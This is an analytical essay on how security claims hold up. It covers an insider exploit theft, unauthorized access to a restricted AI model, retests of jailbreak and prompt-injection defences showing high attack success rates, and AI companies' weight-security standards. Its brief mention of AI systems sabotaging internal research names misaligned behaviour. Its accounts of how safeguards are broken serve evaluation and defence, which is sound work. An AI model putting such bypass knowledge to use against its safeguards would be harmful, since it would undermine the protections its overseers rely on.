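Peter Williams had access, authority and knowledge. He was an executive at Trenchant, and its general manager from October 2024. Trenchant, part of the defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Williams admitted stealing eight components of those tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

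Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, which is a strong defence against outsiders, but Williams already had access to the network. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an account drawn largely from court documents, reports that he had "super user" access, which let him see all the network's data, activity and logs. He copied the code to a portable device and took it away. The thefts began in 2022, and the company learned of a leak only in October 2024, when the FBI told it that a foreign broker had some of its code.

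Trenchant then opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee it. Reports differ on the extent of his role. Lawfare says he was in charge of the investigation and fired a researcher whom the company suspected. SecurityWeek cites reports that Williams personally blamed the researcher. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* says a colleague carried out the inquiry under Williams's supervision. The researcher told TechCrunch that Williams suspended him on a video call, on suspicion of working for another firm, and never gave a reason for his later dismissal.

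The court papers do not address whether Williams steered suspicion towards the researcher. Prosecutors say that he "stood idly by" while the man took the blame, which is a serious accusation but a lesser one than framing him. The Department of Justice's announcement does not mention the inquiry. There is good evidence that Williams oversaw it, delivered the suspension and kept quiet.

The inquiry concluded that nobody had compromised the secure network except a former employee, who had improperly connected a device to the internet that was meant to stay offline. The thief had used his own network access to take the code, and his authority meant he could influence what the company believed about the theft. If a customer had asked Trenchant that winter whether its network was secure, honest staff could have given a reassuring answer based on an inquiry the thief had supervised. Penetration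 testers are unlikely to find this kind of weakness, because managers commission the test and receive the report.

### The guessed address of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The report relied on an unnamed source and documents, and the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

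Later accounts stress different parts of the story. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) emphasises that the group guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named other models' addresses. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says the group used the login of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, along with details from a breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training for AI. In Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the contractor's employee got in alone and then let others in.

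These versions are consistent if the group used the employee's login to enter the contractor's environment and the naming pattern to find the model there. In that case, no further check stopped them from using it. It remains unclear whether the employee's account was meant to have access to Mythos Preview. If it was, the group mainly abused legitimate access. Otherwise, only the secrecy of the model's address kept them out, and Kerckhoffs's principle explains why that failed, since everyone who had used the other models or read the leaked details knew the pattern.

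The accounts also differ on how the incident ended. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. Five days later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin from California's state cyber security centre, reported that three people had got in and that Anthropic said it had revoked their access. Both can be true, since the access may have ended between the two reports. The bulletin gives 14 April as the date of the model's preview, which is probably a mistake.

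Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, which none of the other reports confirms. The group could use the model, but nobody has reported that it copied the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That would have been more serious, because anyone who has the weights can run the model.

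### From insiders to outsiders

Companies often promise protection against outsiders while excluding some of their own staff, as Anthropic does in one of its security standards. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, objects that a system open to many insiders is open to many outsiders too, because many outsiders can hack an insider. It offers this as a short argument without data. Spelled out, and widened to include bribery and threats, it runs as follows:

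1. Each of many insiders could defeat the system alone.
2. An outsider can get control of at least one of them, by stealing a login, paying or threatening.
3. Whoever controls that insider can do what the insider could do.
4. So the outsider can defeat the system.

The second step depends heavily on the number of insiders. Suppose an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining control of any given employee within a year, independently of the others. With n such employees, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The last column gives the chance if the company requires two people to act together, so that the outsider needs at least two of the n:

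| Employees who could do it | Outsider needs one | Outsider needs two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, but the pattern does not depend much on it. A two-person rule protects a secret far better when ten people can reach it than when a thousand can. In reality the chances are also not independent, because a login device can protect all the staff at once if it is well designed, or expose them all if it has a flaw.

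Both cases above support the argument. One of the people who used Mythos Preview worked at the contractor, so the group did not need to break in. The Russian broker advertised its prices, offering up to $20 million for some phone-hacking tools by September 2023, so it did not have to hack Trenchant or even look for an employee. One of Williams's contracts, for $2 million, was in line with a public offer. Such an advertisement reaches insiders at every company like Trenchant, and the buyer needs only one insider to reply.

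The third step is weaker. A stolen login gives an attacker the employee's access, including any documents the account can open. It does not give him her authority over colleagues who know her voice, her sense of what behaviour would look odd, or her physical presence. A hacker in another country with Williams's password could not have plugged a drive into a network that had no internet connection. He would have had to recruit or threaten Williams, and people approached in this way can refuse and report it.

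One weapon stopped remote users but not insiders, so the argument's conclusion does not follow from its first step alone. But by the Pentagon's definitions, a remote attacker who bribes a sailor is no longer acting only as a remote user. Since a foreign state can afford that bribe, the test result does not show whether one could get in.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the selected companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. That inference is fair, but he went too far in adding that if a random online forum had got in, China had already done so. The incident shows that a capable state probably could have got in, but it is not evidence that one did. A company that excludes many of its staff from a security claim should therefore also be less confident that its system resists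 capable outsiders. How much less depends on how many staff it excludes and whether they could do the damage remotely.

### Asking staff how they would break in

Insiders' knowledge of a system makes them dangerous, but it also makes them the best source on its weaknesses. GAO reports that one Pentagon test team exploited ten vulnerabilities that a weapon's managers already knew about from earlier assessments. The managers could have listed these unrepaired flaws without a test if someone had asked and they had felt free to answer.

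Asking employees how they would break in is likely to reveal more than asking them whether the system is secure. Someone can test a proposed route, but by Herley's asymmetry, no observation can confirm that a system is secure. An employee who describes a route can also mention the old server without accusing anyone of neglect, whereas one who says the system is insecure is criticising her colleagues and perhaps her boss.

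Williams gave FBI agents an answer of this kind in July 2025, while he was still pretending to help them and only days after he had sent the broker another stolen tool. He said that the most likely way to take code from Trenchant's secure network without setting off an alarm was for someone with access to download it to a portable device. Zero Day reports that he later admitted having done exactly that. The case shows that such an answer can be accurate even when the person giving it has strong reason to mislead. It is weak evidence that honest staff would do as well, because Williams was describing something he had already done. His answer also described only the method and did not identify who had used it.

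The experiment in *Less is More* offers indirect support. Developers told to look for security problems found far more vulnerabilities than those who were not. But a manager who asks whether a system is secure also mentions security, so the experiment does not compare the effects of the two questions. A proper test would put one question to half of a company's engineers and the other to the rest, then count the real flaws each half revealed.

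The second question can also mislead. Security professionals in de Wit and colleagues' survey rated a theft as more likely when the description included more detail, and an employee who knows the building can describe a route in detail. A manager may then think a break-in is likely when the employee has shown only that it is possible. The company can correct for this by sending testers along each suggested route and recording which work. After a few rounds, it would also know whose suggestions tend to be right, feedback that security staff rarely get.

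Staff can describe only the routes of attack they have noticed. Pentagon officials told GAO that programme offices might not know which industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines, were inside their weapons. Experts and test officials added that the offices had generally not understood all the ways information flowed in and out. If asked how they would break in, staff in those offices could have named the flaws already on their lists, but probably not a radio receiver that none of them thought of as a way in.

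## What happens when designers test their own AI defences

Research on AI defences often produces two figures for the same system, one from its defenders and one from people attacking it, which audits of weapons and government departments seldom do. Designers of a defence usually publish an attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that got past it in their own tests, and many release their code. Anyone who doubts the figure can attack the same defence and publish their own.

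Cryptographers have long expected a system to do worse when other people attack it than when its designer does. In *Schneier's Law*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier quotes Charles Babbage's 1864 remark that everyone who knows a little about deciphering believes he can construct a cipher nobody else can read. Schneier's own version is that anyone, however clueless, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The writer Cory Doctorow named this "Schneier's law" in 2004. Schneier says his own contribution, if he made one, was to extend the old idea from ciphers to all security systems.

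The law follows from how designers work. They look for a weakness, repair it, look again, and stop when they find no more. Even a designer who is poor at attacking reaches that point eventually. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, compares such a designer to an engineer whose first three bridges collapsed and whose fourth has stood for a month.

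Suppose nine in ten new ciphers are weak. If an amateur would spot a weakness one time in ten, his failure to find one lowers the chance that his cipher is weak only from 90% to 89%. If an expert would spot one 95% of the time, her failure lowers the chance to 31%. Schneier therefore asks designers what they have broken. A comment on his page quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann devised a cipher he thought no government could crack. Years later, he found it in introductory textbooks as code-breaking homework.

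### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

AI researchers had the same experience with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Designers of a defence report its accuracy under attack, which is the share of altered pictures that the program still labels correctly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. The designers had argued that their defences would resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model and the defence. Athalye and colleagues stayed within each paper's threat model, altering images no more than its designers had allowed. Six defences failed completely, with accuracy under attack between 0% and 9%, and a seventh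 failed partly, at 55%.

All seven defences disrupted the standard software for finding harmful alterations, but the harmful alterations still existed. The designers saw the software fail and mistook this for resistance. An eighth defence, adversarial training, teaches a model with attacks generated during its training. It kept 47% accuracy, and the retest did not contradict its designers' claims. Those designers had already run all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for detecting the mistake made with the other seven.

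Designers then began testing with adaptive attacks, which are built using knowledge of the defence they target. Almost no designers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although designers had tested almost all of them with adaptive attacks. One defence's accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0.16%. Its designers had combined it with adversarial training, and the combination did worse than adversarial training alone. Another defence, which its designers said detected 71.4% of altered pictures, detected none.

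Many of the designers' adaptive tests were weak. Some designers reused an attack built for an earlier defence. The designers who reported 50% stopped their attacks after 20 to 40 steps, possibly before the attacks had finished improving. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. They contacted the designers of all thirteen defences, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

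These designers knew their defences better than anyone, but they may have failed to find the weaknesses because they lacked the motive to keep attacking. A successful attack could have kept them from publishing.

### Twelve defences for language models

People attack language models, the programs behind chatbots, mostly with words. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its maker has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email, so that the model acts for the attacker.

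Many designers of defences against these attacks went back to weaker tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded against their model, which was trained to ignore injected instructions. In the retest, 96% did. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that their detector missed almost no attacks, but the retesters got past it every time. They also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks. PIGuard, another detector, did best, with 71% of attacks succeeding, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 74% to 39%.

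Nasr and colleagues tested seven of the defences on simulated office tasks with several models. In the table, "fixed" is the success rate of one standard attack, and "adaptive" is the success rate of an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per task.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
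| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A designer who tested any of the seven defences this way would have measured a 0% attack success rate and could easily have credited the defence. Only three of the seven lowered the adaptive search's success rate on that model by more than ten percentage points. Fixed sets of attacks are especially misleading for defences that learn from known attacks, because the test may resemble the training material.

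A modest effort would have exposed most of these failures. The median successful search took 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and the defence.

Knowing how the defence worked also helped attackers. MELON relies on a hidden check that its designers assumed attackers would not know about. On one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the check and 95% with full knowledge of it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that attackers know how a system works, the 95% figure is the one to plan for, although 76% is already high.

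More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences, competing for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them. A designer who tests a defence only with automated attacks may therefore still overrate it.

The retest counts a scenario as lost if any attempt succeeds, so defences that mainly slow attackers down score badly. In one contest scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against an undefended Gemini model and 0.4% worked when MELON protected it. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 800 tries would still have a 96% chance of at least one success against MELON. Suspending the attacker after 20 tries would reduce that chance to about 8%, compared with 90% without MELON. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored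 the resources an attacker would need and asked only whether each defence could fail.

Attack designers also test their own work, and their figures can be inflated too. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one type of jailbreak had a measured success rate of 96.0% when a program judged the answers by keywords, but 2.7% when an AI model judged them by stricter instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its testers could not reproduce some published success rates. Lenient judging does not explain the 2025 results, because Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand.

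### Whether the retesters chose easy targets

Neither group of retesters picked obviously bad work, though a company could object that these were academic prototypes and that retesters choose defences they expect to break. Tramèr and colleagues took only defences that had passed peer review at a leading conference, chose one for each basic idea, and published the results for all thirteen. The twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested included Model Armor, a commercial Google product.

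The objection is partly right, though, because the retesters left out some of the defences most likely to hold. Athalye and colleagues excluded two with mathematical proofs of security. Nasr and colleagues excluded designs in which the model plans its actions before it reads anything an attacker could have written, because the team's own attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit only a limited range of tasks, but their exclusion means that "twelve out of twelve" is not an estimate of how often AI defences fail in general.

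At least one designer's claim has survived an independent adaptive test. Progent enforces rules on an AI agent's actions from outside the model, and its designers had reported that their own adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a success rate of 2.6% for a new adaptive attack, compared with 4.2% for a standard one. The retesters wrote only one kind of attack by hand, so a more persistent team might succeed more often.

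*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also favours checks outside the model. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself worked for 247 to 277 rounds of attack and then failed almost completely, so a designer who stopped after 200 rounds would have reported a near-perfect result. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, the success rate of similar attacks is below about 0.02%, but this limit doesn't apply to new kinds of attack.

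### Deployed safeguards under paid and official attack

Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI programs that screen conversations and block help with subjects such as chemical weapons. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak.

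The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the company built a more practical version and opened it to public attack for a week in February 2025. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. It held for five days. Four entrants, one of them using a universal jailbreak, then got answers to all eight questions and shared $55,000.

The two results differ less than they seem to. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, on average once every 3,700 hours, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The public contest was also easier in some ways. An automatic grader told entrants whether their answers were good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them.

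The evidence for the successor needs the same caution. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. If the new system were no stronger than the one in the contest, there would still be about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement. Anthropic says this is the lowest rate of any technique it has evaluated. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems".

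The AI Security Institute's red team has broken every system it tried, its leader says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). But for some models, the time it needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise says that, for certain kinds of harmful request, the expert effort needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Protection is also uneven across types of misuse, and Davies gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 his team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

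Anthropic made a more careful claim for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that company, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and that someone would probably find one eventually. On release day, Davies wrote that his team had needed only a few hours of access to extract harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, the team's jailbreak sometimes worked for tasks with several steps, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic's statement was still true. But a customer who had heard only that statement might have expected the safeguards to hold for more than a few hours.

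Amazon researchers also got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software flaws, which led the US government to restrict the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, and the 2025 retests show that such a result can be a poor guide to how well a defence will handle new ones. The company also reports that US government testers consider its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

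Attackers and companies sometimes disagree about what counts as a break. Another researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5, but Anthropic replied that some of his examples came from other models and the rest contained only general public information, according to SecurityWeek.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Between 2018 and 2025, the gap between designers' own results and later retests showed little sign of narrowing for published research defences. Nearly all designers had adopted adaptive tests by 2020, yet all thirteen defences retested that year failed. In the 2025 retest, the success rate of attacks against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. The three retests covered different defences and problems, so they don't establish a precise trend.

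The gap looks smaller for the best-protected commercial models, partly because their makers claim less. Anthropic, for example, said that testers had found no universal jailbreak but probably would in time. Later attacks are much less likely to contradict that statement than a claim that almost no attacks succeed. The safeguards have also improved, and experts now need hours or days to break some that they could once break in minutes.

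That progress has not reached every company. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four companies' leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*). They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as explosives. Out of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each one cost about $58 to find for Grok and $278 for Gemini. When experts chose 500 combinations, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, so the testers' skill mattered a great deal. None were universal against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

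FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so its clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same weakness as the designers' own fixed tests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that, among its automated attacks, persuasion and adaptive attacks produced 97% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5, while fixed templates produced almost none.

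Measured resistance also depends on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but 66% at the largest budget. A company could honestly publish either number, so customers need to know the budget as well as the rate. Outside attackers will probably keep producing these rates. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for breaking leading companies' models, fifteen times the prize money in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

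A good result can also stop being accurate when the company updates the model. In the automated study of Claude models, a single persuasive message succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Anyone who relied on the earlier result would have underestimated the attack's success rate against the later model by a factor of about 18.

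## What AI companies claim about their own security

A user who jailbreaks a model gets past its safeguards, but the model still runs on the company's computers, where staff may notice and close the account. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers without the company's classifiers, and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The company cannot take the copy back or see how it is used.

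In its policy proposals of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists the theft of an advanced model's weights as a critical safety incident in its own right. One danger is that a stolen model would help terrorists build a biological weapon. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, worries more about the theft of models that can greatly speed up AI research. If rivals can steal such a model at once, its developer has no lead and cannot slow down to work on safety without letting them overtake it.

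Some people are unsure whether the theft of AI models would be bad on balance. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has written that he doesn't know whether good security at Anthropic would help or harm the world. One argument in the discussion under his post is that companies may hesitate to spend $100 billion training a model that competitors can steal. Another is that a stolen copy lets outsiders check what a secretive company has built, though the person who made this argument called it a terrible way to audit anyone. Theft also gives the model to whoever is best at stealing, who may not be careful with it.

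### RAND's five levels

Companies and their critics often describe the protection of weights with a scale that RAND published in 2024. Each level names the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy opportunities
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: leading state agencies on routine operations
- SL5: the most capable states on operations they treat as a top priority

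A company that says it has reached SL3 is specifying which asset it protects and against which class of attacker, which is much better than just calling itself secure. But the claim doesn't specify how long the protection should last, and saying that the defenses will "probably" stop an attack could mean a 60% chance or a 95% chance.

Stein-Perlman argues that companies will need SL5 once AI makes their researchers many times faster, but that their published plans stop at SL3 or SL4. He gathers from conversations with security specialists that a company would need about two years to reach SL5 even if it spared no expense. The precautions would also slow its research, so he expects no company to adopt them unless its competitors do too.

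### What the companies promise

The table puts three companies' published standards into the form used earlier for the payroll company's claim.

| | Asset | Attacker | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Weights of its more dangerous models | Most non-state attackers, with exceptions | None stated | "Highly protected" |
| OpenAI, "High" standard | Models that reach its "High" capability threshold | None named | None stated | None stated |
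| Google DeepMind | Models that reach a listed capability level | Those at RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the model | None stated | None stated, beyond RAND's "probably" |

OpenAI's standard lists sensible themes, but AI Lab Watch finds it too vague for anyone to tell whether a company meets it. Stein-Perlman guesses that the themes amount to SL2 or slightly better. Even if a criminal gang stole the weights, the theft would hardly refute the standard, because OpenAI never promised to keep out criminal gangs.

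Google DeepMind is clearer about attackers because it uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement, and roughly SL3 for those slightly less capable. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, praised this use of the scale. Stein-Perlman sees no reason to find the plans credible, since they lack details and any way to hold the company to them. The two judgments are compatible, because a company can state clearly what security a model should have without showing that any model has it. DeepMind also describes its security levels as recommendations and says that adopting them may depend on what other companies do.

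OpenAI has a similar escape clause. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Customers therefore can't assume that the current safeguards will stay in place once a less careful competitor catches up.

Other developers promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, which its reviewers graded C− and D. It found that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had none of their own. The three Chinese companies in that group have signed a shared set of commitments that includes regular penetration tests, but a promise to test doesn't show which attackers the companies expect to keep out.

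### "Highly protected against most attackers"

Anthropic's claim is the most specific, so it's the easiest to criticise. Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The numbering resembles RAND's, but the scales are separate. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, whereas ASL-3 leaves out the insiders best placed to steal the weights.

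Under the version of the standard published in May 2025, Anthropic had to evaluate whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It listed the attackers it meant:

- hacktivists, who hack for a political cause
- criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- its own employees
- state programmes that attack many targets with standard techniques

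It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, and two kinds of insider described below.

Without the list, "most attackers" in this claim could mean almost anything. If 990 amateurs and ten intelligence agencies wanted the weights, a company that stopped only the amateurs would be protected against 99% of its attackers. "Highly protected" remains vague even with the list. One reader might take it to mean a 10% chance of theft each year and another a 0.1% chance. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft would be 41% at the first rate and 0.5% at the second.

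In the appendix on weight security to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic describes ten controls. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive networks. Anthropic says its weights take up several terabytes. Copying two terabytes would take a thief 33 minutes at a gigabyte per second but 23 days at a megabyte per second, and security staff would have that long to notice. Other controls allow only approved software to run on employees' computers, require a physical security key at login, and require a second employee to approve each request for access to the weights.

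These are good measures, and a company that publishes them tells outsiders more than most do. But the tests of American weapons showed that a list of controls is weak evidence of security, because a thief may find a way around them.

### The change of May 2025

Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, such as an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. On that day it extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defined the second group by access rather than skill, so it includes anyone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

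Among employees, the claim therefore still covers only those who cannot even ask for access, such as recruiters, who would have to break in much as an outsider would. The claim would still be true if an engineer with permission to work on those systems stole the weights.

In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. It gives its reasons in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks:

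1. The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses arises when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model.
2. A universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them that.
3. Few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk.
4. The dangers it associated with automated AI research at that level came mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

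The argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the weights private. It's weaker if the thief posts them online, because a single theft would then permanently give everyone a model without safeguards, while a company can usually fix a jailbreak. Jailbreaks are the more likely route, which is a good reason to work on them first, but that doesn't show that theft by employees is unlikely. The third reason also overlooks outsiders who steal an employee's login or bribe the employee.

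Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch notes that the exception came at the last minute, and presumes that Anthropic was about to be bound by the old standard and couldn't meet it. He has no inside evidence, and a company might well re-examine a rule just before it takes effect. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave a reason closer to his, writing that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it had said that the risk did not warrant the protection. Both reasons can be true, but Anthropic did not mention in the 2025 changelog that the protection was also out of reach.

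Anthropic's security claim excludes employees who can request access, but the company may be better protected against them than the claim implies. Its rule about a second approver, for instance, mainly restrains these employees, though Anthropic doesn't promise that such rules are enough to stop them.

### The wording now in force

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, does not contain the phrase "highly protected". In it, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections and describes the security protections among them as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic adds that it cannot make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

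Other documents use the phrase in a softer form. The February Risk Report uses it for what the safeguards "aim to be". In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans last updated in October, Anthropic (2026) calls it a goal that it hopes and expects to keep meeting, and says it cannot assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. This wording is honest, because nobody can give that assurance, but it also makes the claim harder to refute, since a theft by a criminal gang would show only that Anthropic had missed a goal.

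Anthropic has softened its plans for defending against states in the same way. Earlier versions of its policy included a future ASL-4 standard that would protect model weights from "state-level adversaries". Version 3.4 instead recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate much of AI research. For models that can automate research, it also recommends controls that even the chief executive cannot bypass. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. For automated research, it plans to complete ambitious security research projects and to log and analyse all its important development work.

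*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's detailed reading of the company's report, says the report keeps the narrower scope for today's protections. The report's appendix on weight security covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers that use previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet stop the excluded attackers.

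Anthropic's admission about itself should count for a lot, because a company gains little by admitting weakness. Its statement about its competitors should count for less, since Anthropic cannot inspect their defences and would look worse if one of them were ahead. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that securing model weights matters a great deal and complains that this security is "still stuck at ASL-3".

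Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is renting computers from more providers, whose security varies. AI is improving faster than defences, so less skilled attackers can do more. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through legitimate access, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Anthropic's main answer is a programme of improvements due by July 2027. The company writes in its roadmap that security depends on the weakest link, yet it aims to complete "a strong majority" of the listed items. An attacker needs only one weak link, so the programme's value depends heavily on which items remain undone. In October the company added the physical security of data centres to the list, as it prepares to run more of its own.

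### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Claude also runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three companies have AI businesses of their own. Habryka argued in late 2025 that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its policy. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams.
2. That includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
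3. With a senior executive's support, such a team could get almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. So Anthropic is not highly protected against attackers it promised to resist.

For the fourth step, he cites an Anthropic paper on what data centres would need to do to protect a model from people with physical access. He says most of those measures are not yet standard practice.

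Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections to every environment where its models run, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether Anthropic was confident that no provider could take the weights even with an executive's backing, and agreed that such confidence would settle the matter. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

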